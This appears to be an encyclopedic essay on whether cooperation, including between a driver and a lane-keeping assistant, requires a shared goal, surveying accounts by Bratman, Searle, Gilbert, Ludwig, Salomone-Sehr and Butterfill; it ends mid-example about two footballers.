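# Whether cooperation between humans and machines requires a shared goal

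## What counts as a shared goal, and what counts as cooperation

In human–machine cooperation, a person and an automatic system work on the same task, as when a driver and a steering assistant control the same car. Researchers disagree about what makes such work cooperation. Many philosophers hold that agents cooperate only if they share a goal or an intention. Other researchers, mainly in ergonomics (the study of how people work with equipment) and recent philosophy of action, hold that agents can cooperate by adjusting their activities to one another as they go, even if they don't share a goal.

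In a car with a lane-keeping system, a camera finds the lane markings, a computer works out a path down the middle of the lane, and a motor applies a small turning force to the steering wheel to bring the car towards that path. The driver comes up behind a cyclist and moves over to leave room. For a second or two, the motor pushes the wheel one way while the driver pushes it the other. The driver grips harder, the car passes the cyclist, and the two forces act in the same direction again.

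Were the driver and the system cooperating during those two seconds? Each was responding to what the other did to the wheel, and both were helping to keep the car on the road, but they were steering for different paths. Anyone who thinks cooperation requires a shared goal therefore has to say which goal must be shared and what counts as sharing it.

### Goals, intentions and purposes

The word "goal" has two uses. Some psychologists mean a state inside an agent that causes its behaviour. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022) point out in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* that others mean the outcome to which an action is directed. The second use is more convenient for comparing people with machines. In this sense, the goal of tilting a bottle over a glass is a full glass, even if the wine misses the glass.

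An intention is a state that commits an agent to a course of action. According to Salomone-Sehr's *Cooperation*, a 2022 article in the journal *Ethics*, someone who intends to paint a house must, to be rational, choose means likely to get it painted, avoid new intentions that clash with painting it, and not give up at an obstacle they could get past. The plan can be vague at first, but it must rule out some options, or the person has committed to nothing.

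Actions can have goals without intentions. Stephen Butterfill writes this as "goal != intention" in his lecture notes, *Joint Action Lecture 08*. His example is motor representation, the nervous system's low-level specification of what a movement should achieve, such as grasping an egg.

A purpose is what an activity serves, and the people doing it need not have that purpose in mind. In Salomone-Sehr's example, a firm's employees work staggered shifts because this raises productivity and so profit. Profit explains the shifts, though an employee may not care about profit at all. The lane-keeping system's steering likewise has a goal (a car near the middle of the lane) and serves a purpose that the system's manufacturer chose. It is much harder to tell whether the system has intentions.

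### Five senses of "shared goal"

| Sense | What it means | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Matching goals | Each participant separately has a goal with the same content | Two strangers pick up bottles on one beach, each wanting the beach clean |
| Shared intention | Participants intend, individually in an interlocking way or as a group, that they do something together | Two friends intend to paint their house together |
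| Collective goal | An outcome to which several agents' actions, taken together, are directed, whether or not anyone intends it as a joint outcome | One person holds up a glass while another pours, and the two actions together are directed to filling it |
| Common purpose | What interlocking activities serve, even if some or all participants neither know nor care about it | Workers on an assembly line carry out a supervisor's project while thinking about their wages |
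| Common payoff | Every party ranks all outcomes identically | Two friends lose each other in a crowd and care only about meeting, not about where |

The collective goal is the least familiar of these. Butterfill explains it with an example in which prosecco from a bottle misses the glass and lands on the trousers of a man called Zach. Each drop fell from the bottle, but no single drop soaked the trousers; all the drops together soaked them once. Similarly, several actions may each be directed to an outcome, or they may be directed to it only as a set, in which case the outcome is a collective goal.

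Butterfill also gives a sufficient condition for a collective goal. An outcome G is a collective goal of the agents' actions if (a) those actions are coordinated and (b) coordination of that type would normally make G more probable. This condition doesn't refer to the agents' mental states. For example, two people can lift a heavy block by pulling on opposite ends of a rope that runs to it through pulleys. The rope coordinates their actions because it relates the force that one exerts to the force that the other exerts. Butterfill conjectures that pheromones may sometimes play the same role in coordinating the actions of ants.

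Common payoff comes from game theory, and computer scientists who study systems of several artificial agents use it heavily. Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, report that these researchers often call agents "fully cooperative" when they have common interests or the same utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every outcome). In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards, fully cooperative agents all try to maximise the same sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

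Someone who denies that cooperation needs a shared goal in one of these senses may well accept that it needs one in another. The beach cleaners have matching goals, but neither intends that they clean the beach together, and what one does makes no difference to what the other does. They may not even have a common payoff, since each might prefer that the other do more of the work. On the assembly line there is a common purpose but no shared intention, and the workers' goals don't match either if one wants wages and the next wants a promotion. The house painters can share an intention without having a common payoff, since one may prefer red and the other blue, provided they are willing to settle on a colour. The friends in the crowd rank every outcome alike but may still fail to find each other.

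The senses are not completely independent, though. People who act on a shared intention give their actions a collective goal, so anyone who denies the collective goal must also deny the shared intention. But actions can have a collective goal without a shared intention, as the rope example shows. Collective goals and common purposes are also closely related, and an assembly line usually has both. A collective goal is an outcome that the coordination makes more likely, while a common purpose is what the activity is for. Salomone-Sehr makes a common purpose a condition of cooperation, whereas Butterfill says that a collective goal by itself implies nothing about cooperation.

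In the car example, whether the driver and the system share a goal depends on which sense of "shared goal" is meant. They have no common payoff, because the driver prefers the wide path to the central one and the system's software scores the central one higher. They can share an intention only if the system can have intentions. They do have a common purpose, because both contribute to the car's safe progress. Whether they have a collective goal depends on whether, in pairs like this one, steering that adjusts in this way normally makes a safe passage more likely. Whether their goals match depends on how finely the goals are described. "Stay on the road" describes the outcome of both steering efforts, while "pass well clear of the cyclist" describes only the driver's.

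### Coordination, cooperation, collaboration and joint action

Authors use these four words in different ways, and some apparent disagreements are only about the words.

Coordination at its weakest is only mutual adjustment. Salomone-Sehr calls this weak coordination and gives the example of two boxers in a clinch, who fit every move to each other's while each tries to frustrate the other. Salomone-Sehr reserves the word "coordination" on its own for activities that interlock in the service of a common purpose. This excludes the boxers, who have no common purpose, and the beach cleaners, whose activities don't interlock. Game theorists use the word for a combination of actions from which anyone who departs alone leaves both themselves and others worse off. Malone and Crowston, quoted by Nandi and Eliott, include a goal in their definition of coordination, "the act of managing interdependencies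 between activities performed to achieve a goal".

"Cooperation" is even more ambiguous than "shared goal". The biologist Martin Nowak calls a cooperator someone who takes a loss so that another individual benefits. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis define cooperation as taking part with others in a mutually beneficial activity. Philosophers who follow Michael Bratman relate it to shared intentions and exclude coercion and deception. In research on artificial agents, as Nandi and Eliott show, the word covers anything from exchanging information to having identical objectives.

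Butterfill thinks the two definitions from biology and economics miss something. His example is a married couple, both economists, who choose whatever keeps their combined burden lowest, even when that leaves one of them with all the hard work. After they divorce, each minimises only his or her own burden, though they still do things together that benefit both. Butterfill finds their actions more cooperative during the marriage, a difference that neither definition captures. He therefore proposes a notion of cooperation that comes in degrees. On this notion, actions are more cooperative the more weight each agent gives to the balance, across everyone's actions, between how well the actions suit their goals and how much they demand. He admits that he has no argument against an opponent who insists that the contrast isn't about cooperation.

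"Collaboration" is often used as a synonym for cooperation. Some engineers avoid the word because its equivalents in Dutch and German have negative connotations. Others treat collaboration as a special kind of cooperation, and Nandi and Eliott leave open whether it is.

"Joint action", the psychologists' term, is the broadest. In *Joint action*, Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006) offered a working definition of it as any social interaction in which two or more individuals coordinate where and when they act in order to change something in their surroundings. Washing dishes with a partner and helping a child get dressed both qualify. Joint action in this sense requires no shared intention, and Butterfill (2017) observes that it is a broader and simpler notion than the intentional shared agency that philosophers tend to study. Whether it includes the boxers, who coordinate closely and do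 change things, is less clear, because the definition doesn't specify whether the individuals must aim for the same change.

### The two theses

The goal requirement is the claim that agents cooperate only if they share a goal. One clear case of cooperation without a shared goal would refute it. People who share a goal but fail to cooperate don't refute it, because the claim is only that a shared goal is necessary for cooperation, not that it is enough.

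If a shared goal is sufficient for cooperation, then agents who share a goal always cooperate. The case of the beach cleaners counts against this claim if sharing a goal just means having matching goals. Salomone-Sehr challenges the claim for shared intentions with a case borrowed from Bratman, in which Japanese troops and their British prisoners share an intention to build a bridge over the River Kwai. Salomone-Sehr argues that the troops' coercive power keeps the building from being cooperative, whatever the prisoners intend.

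Each of the five senses of "shared goal" gives a different requirement for cooperation, and a person can accept one and reject another. Salomone-Sehr, for example, holds that cooperation requires a common purpose but not shared intentions. On this account, people cooperate if and only if their activities interlock in the service of a common purpose and none of them undermines another's agency.

The coordination view holds that agents can cooperate without a shared goal by adjusting their interacting activities to one another in real time. This modest version claims only that such cooperation is possible, so a single genuine case would establish it. The view and the goal requirement cannot both be true if "shared goal" has the same sense in each. Both would be false if agents sometimes cooperated without a shared goal, but only by means other than real-time adjustment. A more ambitious version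 holds that the right kind of adjustment is sufficient for cooperation. Its defenders must explain which kind that is, because if weak coordination were enough, the boxers would count as cooperating.

Neither thesis implies what an engineer should build. Even if cooperation doesn't require a shared goal, giving a machine the user's goal may be the easiest way to make it cooperate.

The goal requirement comes from the philosophy of collective action. Butterfill and Sinigaglia tentatively trace the contemporary debate to a 1988 paper by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller and to John Searle's 1990 response. The debate is about how acting together differs from acting side by side. For example, members of a flash mob in a café who noisily open their newspapers on cue are acting together, but a customer who happens to open hers at the same moment isn't acting with them, even if her movements are the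 same. The usual explanation is that the members of the mob share an intention, though Bratman, Searle and Margaret Gilbert each analyse shared intention differently. Salomone-Sehr suspects that this explanation rests on an analogy with individual action. A sneeze isn't an action because the sneezer's intentions don't help produce it, so it can seem that a set of behaviours isn't a collective action unless a shared intention produces it. The field's vocabulary, like that of cooperation, is unsettled. Butterfill and Sinigaglia list twelve labels for acting jointly and leave open whether they all name one phenomenon.

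The coordination view has earlier roots in ergonomics. During the 1990s, researchers on air traffic control studied how human controllers and computer aids could handle the same traffic, and the French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc came to define cooperation as the management of interference, meaning any effect, helpful or harmful, of one agent's activity on another's. *Cooperation between drivers and automation* later applied Hoc's framework to cars. Earlier models of automation had divided tasks between human and machine, mostly according to what the machine required. The paper instead treats the driver and the automation as separate agents that pursue their own goals while trying to facilitate a common task. Their interference can be positive, as when each checks the other, or negative, as when they conflict. The tug at the wheel beside the cyclist looks like negative interference. But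 the description still includes a common task, so a theorist can adopt it and still hold the goal requirement in one of its weaker senses.

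## The view that cooperation needs a shared intention

The best-developed version of the view that cooperation requires a shared goal is that agents cooperate only if they share an intention. The argument for this version starts from what makes one person's behaviour an action.

### The argument from individual action

A woman's arm can go up because she raises it or because somebody else lifts it. The movement is the same, but only in the first case does she do something, and the usual explanation is that her intention produces the movement. Michael Bratman carries this idea over to groups in a passage of his 2014 book *Shared Agency*, which Butterfill quotes in a handout on joint action. Two people paint a house together, Bratman proposes, roughly when they paint it because they share an intention to do so. With a further premise about cooperation, his proposal leads to the goal requirement:

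1. A person's behaviour is an action, and not just something that happens to her, because an intention of hers explains it.
2. Several people can make exactly the same movements when they act together and when each acts alone.
3. By analogy with the single person, an intention makes the difference here too, and it has to be one that they share.
4. Cooperating is a way of acting together.
5. So people cooperate only if they share an intention.

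An example from John Searle supports the second premise. People sitting around a park all run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. Each person's intention is independent of the others'. On another occasion, they make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, concludes that the difference between the two cases must lie in the people's intentions, and perhaps their other attitudes, because everything else is the same.

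The third premise is an analogy, so it doesn't follow strictly from the first two. It is attractive because of what intentions do for one person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* says that a person's intention guides what they do during the day and helps them coordinate. A group that acts together seems to need something that plays the same role.

But everything else in the park isn't quite constant, because the dancers have a choreographer and have presumably rehearsed. A defender of the argument can answer that the choreographer matters only because the dancers intend to follow the choreography. That seems right for a ballet, but it may not be right everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* raises the case of people who together cause severe environmental damage. No single polluter does enough to intend damage on that scale,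 and the polluters aren't organised enough to intend it as a group. If they still count as acting jointly, the third premise is false.

The natural fix is to restrict that premise to joint *intentional* action. The fourth premise must then say that cooperating is a way of acting together intentionally, which is more contentious, since biologists describe insects and bacteria as cooperating. Kirk Ludwig, in a chapter of Fiebich's *Minimal Cooperation and Shared Agency* (2020), treats the biologists' use of the word as borrowed and limits his own claim to social cooperation, in which the cooperators are agents acting intentionally. That limit is reasonable for a theory of human social life, but it excludes some disputed cases from the start, perhaps including machines.

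### The business graduates

People may share an intention whenever they have the same goal and know this about one another. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller's 1988 analysis requires only a little more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a member of a group has the right kind of intention if she intends to do her part in the activity, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this.

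Searle's counterexample, from his 1990 essay *Collective Intentions and Actions*, is a business school class that has studied Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each graduate believes that he can best help humanity by pursuing his own selfish interests, and sets out to do so for that reason. *Invisible-hand explanations* (Tieffenbach, 2013) describes the graduates as pursuing the same ultimate goal and being aware of one another's intentions. Yet they aren't acting together. If they first make a pact to help humanity by each pursuing his own interests, Searle accepts that they have a collective intention, even though each graduate may go on to do exactly what he would have done without the pact.

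If Searle is right, matching goals aren't sufficient for cooperation, even when everyone knows about them. The example also bears on the coordination view, because the graduates who made the pact needn't adjust to one another afterwards. If they are cooperating, real-time adjustment isn't necessary for cooperation. It is less clear what the pact adds. Searle thinks it adds a special kind of intention, but a pact is also an exchange of promises, and the obligations might be what matters. Humanity gets the same benefit with or without the pact. Tieffenbach draws on this to present the invisible hand as a theory on which people's capacity to act jointly is superfluous.

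Tuomela and Miller could reply that each graduate must intend to do his part in a *cooperative* activity. Searle answers that this would presuppose the notion they are trying to analyse. He concludes that the intention people have when they act together, which he calls a we-intention, is primitive. It cannot be analysed as a set of ordinary individual intentions, whatever beliefs accompany them.

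Searle rejects group minds, so he treats a we-intention as a state of one person's mind. A man who thinks he is helping to push a stalled car can have the intention "we are pushing the car" even if the other person is only stretching her calves, or if he is hallucinating and nobody else is there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most participants in the debate accept some version of both the claim that collective intentions are irreducible and the claim that they belong to individuals, and try to reconcile them.

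Searle's own attempt uses two cooks, Smith and Jones, who make a hollandaise sauce. Smith pours and Jones stirs. Jones intends to achieve the collective act of mixing the sauce by means of his individual act of stirring, and Smith intends to achieve it by pouring. Each intention has a collective end but an individual means, which explains how Jones's intention can move his own arm.

Ludwig doubts that there is a special kind of intending. If you are pushing a car and someone joins you, you form some new beliefs and accept her help, but it is hard to believe that your intention turns into a different type of state. In his later chapter he adds an argument from grammar. People can intend to build a boat together and sail it individually, and a single "intend" covers both activities. If the verb had two senses, the sentence would sound like a pun, as "she caught a bus and a cold" does.

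We-intentions can also match by accident. Ludwig imagines three inmates of separate institutions, each of whom dreams that an angel has ordered them to join unknown others in blowing up the Golden Gate Bridge. They escape, plant explosives at different points on the same day and destroy the bridge, without having had any contact. Each seems to have the intention Searle describes, but Ludwig judges that they didn't destroy the bridge together intentionally. Something has to connect different people's intentions, and Searle doesn't explain what that connection is.

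### Bratman's interlocking intentions

Bratman tries to supply the connection with nothing but ordinary intentions. He first asks what a shared intention does for people. It coordinates their activities, coordinates their planning, and gives them a framework for bargaining over details. He then looks for a set of individual attitudes that would do all this. In his 1993 version, you and I share an intention to J, where J is some joint activity, if:

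1. I intend that we J, and you intend that we J.
2. Each of us intends that we J in accordance with and because of both intentions and meshing subplans.
3. All of this is common knowledge between us. Each of us knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

A subplan is one person's plan for how to J. Subplans mesh when it is possible to carry them all out together.

Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, are making dinner. The first condition requires Ana to intend that the two of them make dinner, not merely that she cook some rice. Ben must intend the same.

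The second condition requires each of them to want the dinner to come about partly through the other's intention. Bratman contrasts this with a gangster who intends that you and he go to New York together, but plans to take you there in the boot of his car, whatever you intend. Ana differs from the gangster if she is counting on Ben's wanting to cook with her. Their subplans must also mesh. Ana and Ben needn't have settled yet whether the only chicken goes in a curry or a pie, but each must intend that their plans end up fitting together. It isn't enough that both happen to have planned a curry if neither would have changed plans for the other's sake. Their reasons can differ, however. Ana may be hungry while Ben wants to impress a guest.

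The third condition, common knowledge, fails if Ben has quietly decided to help and Ana thinks he is only tidying up. Bratman includes this condition because people who share an intention normally plan together how to carry it out, and they can't do that if one of them is unaware of the intention.

In "Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992), Bratman sets three further conditions for calling an activity cooperative. The participants must be mutually responsive, which means that each tries to respond to the other's intentions and actions, knowing that the other is trying to do the same. Ben starts the rice when he sees that the sauce is nearly ready, and Ana turns down the heat when the rice is running late. Each must also be committed to the joint activity, so that neither flatmate would drop the dinner for no reason. Finally, they must be committed to mutual support. If Ben can't get the lid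 off a jar, Ana is prepared to open it for him.

Bratman imagines two singers who perform a duet intentionally, each fitting her part to the other's, although neither would help if the other faltered. On his 1992 account, they act together intentionally but don't meet the last requirement, so they aren't engaged in a shared cooperative activity.

These conditions are sufficient for people to share an intention, but Bratman doesn't claim that they are necessary. Fiebich notes in her introduction that the main accounts, including those of Searle, Gilbert and Tuomela, give sufficient rather than necessary conditions for cooperation. A defender of the goal requirement needs a necessary condition. Even if Bratman is right about Ana and Ben, other people might cooperate without such a structure.

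### Whether I can intend what we do

Ana alone can't ensure that she and Ben make dinner together, so one may wonder whether she can intend it. Searle raised this problem with the example of a football team. Executing a pass play can't be the whole content of any player's intention, because no one can execute one alone. David Velleman's version relies on the purpose of intentions, which is to settle whether to do something. If Ben can still decide either way, Ana doesn't seem able to settle what the two of them will do.

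Bratman holds that people can intend more than their own actions. He answers the worry about settling by pointing out that, in cases like Ana's, the flatmates will make dinner if both do as they intend. He adds that each will keep the intention if and only if the other does, because each will know whether the other still has it and will adjust rationally. So each flatmate's intention settles the matter, given the other's.

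This works well once both intentions exist, but it explains less well how the flatmates get started, since until Ben decides, Ana can only predict that he will agree. Ludwig's version avoids some of the difficulty. On his account, Ana intends to contribute to their making dinner according to a shared plan. She needs to believe that she can contribute, but she needn't believe that she can ensure the result.

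Another objection is that Bratman's account is circular. Hans Bernhard Schmid argues that I can intend that *we* J only because we already intend it, so Bratman presupposes the sharing he set out to explain. Bratman responds by describing J in terms that leave open whether it is cooperative. Butterfill gives an example. Two sisters on an aeroplane agree to block the aisle to annoy some drunken passengers behind them. On another plane, two strangers happen to be standing so that between them they block the aisle. Both pairs block the aisle together, in a sense of "together" that requires no shared intention.

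Ludwig makes this neutral sense precise with an analysis of sentences such as "We sang the national anthem". The sentence has two readings, which differ in the order of the quantifiers:

- For each of us, there was a singing of the anthem of which that person was the agent.
- There was a singing of the anthem of which each of us, and nobody else, was an agent.

On the first reading, each of us may have sung alone, while on the second we sang together. Since neither reading refers to an intention, I can intend that we sing in the second sense without presupposing that we already share an intention. The sentence can also be true without a group agent, because its agents are individual people.

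Butterfill supposes that each of the strangers in the aisle correctly expects the other to stay put, and so intends that the two of them block the aisle. Bratman's first condition holds, but they still aren't acting together in the way the sisters are. His other conditions therefore have to make the difference, and Butterfill argues that they don't. Suppose that I intend that we do one thing while you intend that we do another. Each of us intends this in accordance with and because of the other's intention and meshing subplans, and all of it is common knowledge. Our attitudes interlock in just the way Bratman describes, yet we have no shared intention. Bratman could reply that matching intentions and interlocking ones are sufficient only in combination, but he would then have to explain why the combination is sufficient.

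### Young children

Bratman's conditions require people to have intentions about one another's intentions and knowledge about one another's knowledge. Small children seem to act together without anything so elaborate. Many psychologists think that acting with others helps children come to understand minds. But Butterfill argues that if all joint action involves shared intention, and shared intention serves to coordinate people's plans, then a child must already understand minds quite well before she can act with anyone.

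Butterfill quotes experiments with conflicting results on when children can do what Bratman describes. Warneken and Tomasello (2007) gave 14-month-olds a task in which one partner pushes a cylinder up and holds it while the other takes an object out. The infants could retrieve the object, but when it was their turn to push, they often dropped the cylinder just as the partner was reaching in. They did try to get the partner going again when he stopped, which the experimenters thought might show a basic understanding of shared intentionality. Paulus found that seven-year-olds and adults took another person's actions into account when planning their own. Three- and five-year-olds didn't, though they planned when they worked the same apparatus alone. Warneken and colleagues (2014) were more optimistic, finding that three-year-olds could learn to allow for a partner in some circumstances and that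 five-year-olds were already quite skilful.

Malinda Carpenter, who adopts Bratman's account for research on infants, replies that one-year-olds already understand a good deal about other people's goals and intentions and about what they know in common with others. Ludwig replies that his own account is easier for children to satisfy, because it drops the common-knowledge condition and allows for very simple plans. If some children lack even a rudimentary concept of intention, he is willing to call their cooperation "proto-social", a stage on the way to the adult kind.

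That concession weakens Ludwig's position. If two-year-olds who solve a problem together are only on the way to cooperating, the goal requirement holds, but mainly because he has reserved the word "cooperation" for what adults do. Bratman can reply that his conditions are sufficient and leave room for simpler ways of acting together, but then his account doesn't support the claim that cooperation always needs a shared intention of his kind.

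### Whether a shared intention makes an activity cooperative

Searle thinks that the notion of a we-intention implies the notion of cooperation. Butterfill uses this to object to Bratman. People can meet Bratman's conditions for shared intention without being cooperative, as Bratman himself says. If sharing an intention implies cooperating, his conditions can't be sufficient for a shared intention.

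Cases of coercion are the main test of this view. In one of Butterfill's cases, guns sustain a person's intention that he and someone else walk together. Unlike in the trip in the boot of the car, the victim's own intention helps to produce the walk. Bratman says that it may be plausible to call such cases shared intentional activities, but that they seem badly described as cooperative. He admits that his use of the words involves some "linguistic legislation".

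Ludwig, who agrees with Searle that we-intentions imply cooperation, denies that coercion rules cooperation out. If I threaten to torture people unless they help me carry a piano upstairs, and they help, he would say that they cooperate but not voluntarily. Salomone-Sehr, by contrast, thinks that coercion keeps the building of the bridge over the River Kwai from being a cooperative project. A reader may fairly doubt that these cases alone could settle the dispute, since both sides describe the same facts and disagree only about whether to call them "cooperation".

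Butterfill traces the deadlock to a flaw in method. Many philosophers use shared intentions to explain both what cooperation is and what enables people to cooperate, which leaves no independent account of cooperation against which to check a theory of shared intention. If Searle and Bratman analyse shared intention differently, we cannot tell whether they disagree about one thing or are describing two. The same difficulty affects the fourth premise of the argument from individual action. Defining cooperation as acting on a shared intention immediately yields the goal requirement, but does not yet give an opponent any reason to accept the definition.

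### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert thinks Bratman leaves out what people who act together owe each other. Suppose Ben wanders off halfway through the cooking to watch television. Ana can demand that he come back, or at least explain himself. Gilbert thinks Ana has this standing simply because they were making dinner together.

Gilbert explains this by joint commitment, a commitment that two or more people make together and that binds them all. People share an intention to do something when they are jointly committed to emulate, as far as possible, a single body that intends to do it. The commitment begins when each person openly expresses readiness for it. After that, no one can cancel it or release anyone from it without the others' agreement. Anyone who fails to conform therefore wrongs the others and is open to rebuke.

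This gives Gilbert a simple account of the business graduates, since those who made the pact are jointly committed and the others aren't. It also allows people to share an intention that none of them individually still has. If Ana and Ben have both lost interest in the dinner but neither has said so, Gilbert can still say that they intend to make it, whereas Bratman can't, because his first condition would be false of both of them.

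An observation by Abraham Roth gives some support to Gilbert's decision to make the commitment joint from the start, rather than use a pair of ordinary commitments. Suppose Bob commits himself to walking if Sue does, and Sue commits herself to walking if Bob does. Roth points out that each commitment is then, in effect, conditional on itself, so it isn't clear that either of them is committed to anything.

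But her conditions look too strong for a general account of cooperation. Roth also describes someone who goes for a walk with another person but stays noncommittal about it because she suspects the other person may turn out to be irritable. It would be strange to say the two aren't walking together until she commits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some people will find it implausible that nobody can withdraw from a shared activity unilaterally.

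Ludwig objects that Gilbert's model doesn't fit competitive games. Under this model, two people who share an intention to play chess would have to emulate a single body that plays chess. But a single player can't hide her strategy from herself or surprise herself with a fork. Gilbert requires the two to emulate a single body only "as far as possible", but Ludwig doubts that doing so would amount to actually playing chess.

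### How little cooperation requires

Chess raises a question for all these accounts, because people often cooperate only partly. According to Ludwig, Tuomela (1993) drew the boundary strictly in *What is cooperation?*, tying cooperative behaviour to acting on a group intention. He then separated two questions, whether the type of activity is cooperative and whether people engage in it cooperatively. A type of joint action is cooperative if the participants can help one another in their roles, for example by securing what another person needs to start, assisting with the task or protecting them from interference. A person engages uncooperatively by hindering others, free-riding, withholding help or not giving full effort. Chess is therefore an uncooperative type of activity that two people can still play cooperatively.

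Ludwig instead starts with full cooperation, which he says has four features: a shared intention, no conflict of purpose within the activity, willingness to aid, and full effort. He then removes the features other than shared intention to see whether any cooperation is left.

| What is missing | Ludwig's case | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of conflict | Two people play chess, each trying to win | They jointly follow rules that require each to try to win |
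| Willingness to aid | Bratman's duet singers refuse to help each other | Each still sings her part of the duet they intend to sing |
| Non-interference, which is part of willingness to aid | Two brothers rake a lawn and steal leaves from each other's piles | Both intend that they clear the lawn between them |
| Full effort | Factory workers stage a slowdown | They still intend to contribute to production |

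In every case, Ludwig says, some cooperation remains because the participants still share an intention. Each intends to help the group do something according to a shared plan. The plan can have very little detail. Demonstrators need to know little more than the place and the cause, and a spy may know only her own part. The brothers' plan has a margin of error that covers the stealing as long as all the leaves get raked.

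Ludwig applies the same test to war. Armies that observe the Geneva Conventions cooperate on sparing civilians and on arrangements for surrender, and on those matters their states share an intention. But the armies don't cooperate in fighting each other, because an invading army would be just as satisfied if its opponents laid down their arms or died of a plague. A quarrelling couple likewise cooperate in speaking a common language, but not in resolving their quarrel. So Ludwig can accept that there is cooperation within a conflict without calling the conflict itself cooperative.

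To show that a shared intention is necessary for cooperation, Ludwig also needs a case in which people lack one and aren't cooperating. His example is a room full of people practising breathing meditation. Each wants everyone to breathe in the same rhythm and adjusts his breathing to the others', but nobody knows that the others have this goal. Ludwig says they are coordinating without cooperating. He thinks they still wouldn't be cooperating if they discovered that they all had the same goal, because if having the same goal isn't enough for cooperation, knowing about it could hardly make it enough.

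That step doesn't follow, because two conditions that are each insufficient can be sufficient together. Ludwig's second reason is better. Once the meditators know about one another's goals, it would be reasonable for them to start cooperating, which suggests that they haven't started yet. However, they may also see that carrying on as before will be enough to achieve those goals.

Ludwig considers a harder case from David Lewis's theory of conventions. A telephone call drops, and each person gets a payoff of 1 if exactly one of them calls back, and 0 if both call or both wait. Suppose people settle into the habit that the original caller calls back, each prefers to follow the habit if the other does, and all of this is common knowledge. Ludwig regards this as the strongest decision-theoretic case for cooperation without a shared intention. He still calls it mere coordination, because Lewis's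 conditions allow each person to treat the other as a state of nature. He compares it to two cooks who merely take advantage of each other's pouring and stirring, each treating the other as he would a machine that adjusted its rate to his.

If Ludwig is right, a driver who regards the steering assistant in this way isn't cooperating with it, even if the two share the steering smoothly. But his cases only contrast people who share an intention with people who treat one another as part of their surroundings. They leave out the case of someone who recognises the others as agents and fits her work to theirs, but has no intention about what they all do together. Ludwig admits that it is hard to imagine ordinary coordination problems without adding a shared intention, and so hard to judge what would be left without one. Salomone-Sehr thinks the workers on the assembly line are an example of the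 case Ludwig leaves out.

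## Cooperation without a shared intention but with a common purpose

In a 2022 article in *Ethics*, Salomone-Sehr argues that cooperation doesn't require a shared intention. He uses cases such as that of an assembly-line worker who does his job well, and gets on with his supervisor and the people on either side of him, without caring whether the firm makes a profit or knowing what his part of the work is for. Salomone-Sehr thinks that this worker cooperates with the others.

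The argument needs a test for shared intentions that philosophers with different accounts can accept. The proposed test is that people share an intention only if their individual intentions closely overlap in content, or if the group itself has an intention definite enough to commit it to something. Bratman's house painters meet the first condition because each intends that they paint the house, and Gilbert's walkers meet the second because they are committed as a body to going for a walk. If people can cooperate while meeting neither condition, then cooperation doesn't require a shared intention on either account.

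### The factory and the climbing wall

Each assembly-line worker may intend only to do his own job, so the workers' intentions needn't overlap. But perhaps the firm itself intends to make a profit. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can have a mind of its own if it has a procedure for pooling its members' beliefs and aims. Suppose a hiring committee votes on its criteria and on how well each applicant meets them, and John scores highest. The committee then intends to hire John, even if no member does.

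Salomone-Sehr describes an old-fashioned firm whose director makes every decision alone. The employees send him reports, but what the firm does depends only on his preferences and projects. Any intention to maximise profit is his, not the group's. The employees also have no joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, because people have to create such a commitment themselves and be motivated by it. These employees took jobs somebody else had defined, and they act on duties that may not mention any goal of the firm. Salomone-Sehr says they still cooperate, provided nobody undermines anyone else's agency.

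Ludwig could reply that the workers still intend to contribute to what the group does under a shared plan, even if they know very little of the plan. Most real factory workers probably do intend this. To avoid the reply, Salomone-Sehr needs a worker who intends only to fit a door to whatever car body stops in front of him. Such a worker is possible, but the less he has in mind about the others, the more natural it is to say that the director has coordinated his work with theirs and that he merely complies. Salomone-Sehr says that he relies mostly on intuitions at this stage, and the example offers little else to persuade a reader who doesn't share his intuition about this worker.

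In his other main example, which involves no director or contract, Claude is climbing the wall at his gym when his friend Dominique sees him. She has been hoping to practise her teaching, so she starts telling him which holds to grab next. Claude would rather be left alone, but he follows her instructions because he doesn't want to upset her and expects her to turn to her own workout soon. Dominique intends for the two of them to have a lesson, while Claude only puts up with it.

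They may not even agree about the holds. Suppose Dominique names holds she thinks Claude can't reach, so that he will notice nearer ones and use them on his next attempt. Claude, who wants a hard workout, makes an extra effort and reaches the holds she named.

Salomone-Sehr argues that Dominique and Claude's cooperation can't be explained by a vaguer shared intention either, such as to have fun together. An intention too vague to guide what either of them does explains nothing, and if it is definite enough to guide them, then they intend different things, because Dominique enjoys teaching and Claude, if he enjoys anything about it, enjoys not upsetting her. They don't seem to have a joint commitment either, since Claude could climb down, say a polite goodbye and go home, and could reasonably be surprised if Dominique rebuked him for leaving without her agreement.

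The dilemma overlooks a moderately vague description of their intentions. Dominique and Claude both seem to intend that Claude try for the holds she names. That is definite enough to guide both her instructions and his climbing, so their intentions may overlap. If so, the case doesn't show that people can cooperate without overlapping intentions. It still counts against treating Bratman's conditions as necessary for cooperation, because Claude doesn't intend that they have a lesson, let alone that they have it partly because Dominique intends it.

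### The coerced footballer

Searle holds something close to the view that people who share an intention always cooperate. The goal requirement doesn't include this claim, but Salomone-Sehr develops an important part of his own account by arguing against Searle's view.

Salomone-Sehr reads Searle as holding that an activity can be cooperative under one description and not under another. If you and I share an intention to play chess by the rules, and I win, our game was cooperative under the description "playing chess by the rules" but not under the description "the activity that led to your humiliating defeat". On this view, an activity is cooperative under whatever description appears in the participants' shared intention.

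The counterexample is about two footballers on the same team, Azealia and Bryn. They can score by doing equal work and sharing the crowd's admiration, or one can outshine the other by doing most of the work and taking most of the praise. All these ways are equally likely to succeed, provided neither player changes her mind halfway. Each would most like to be the star, but if both try to outshine each other, they won't score, which is the outcome both like least.

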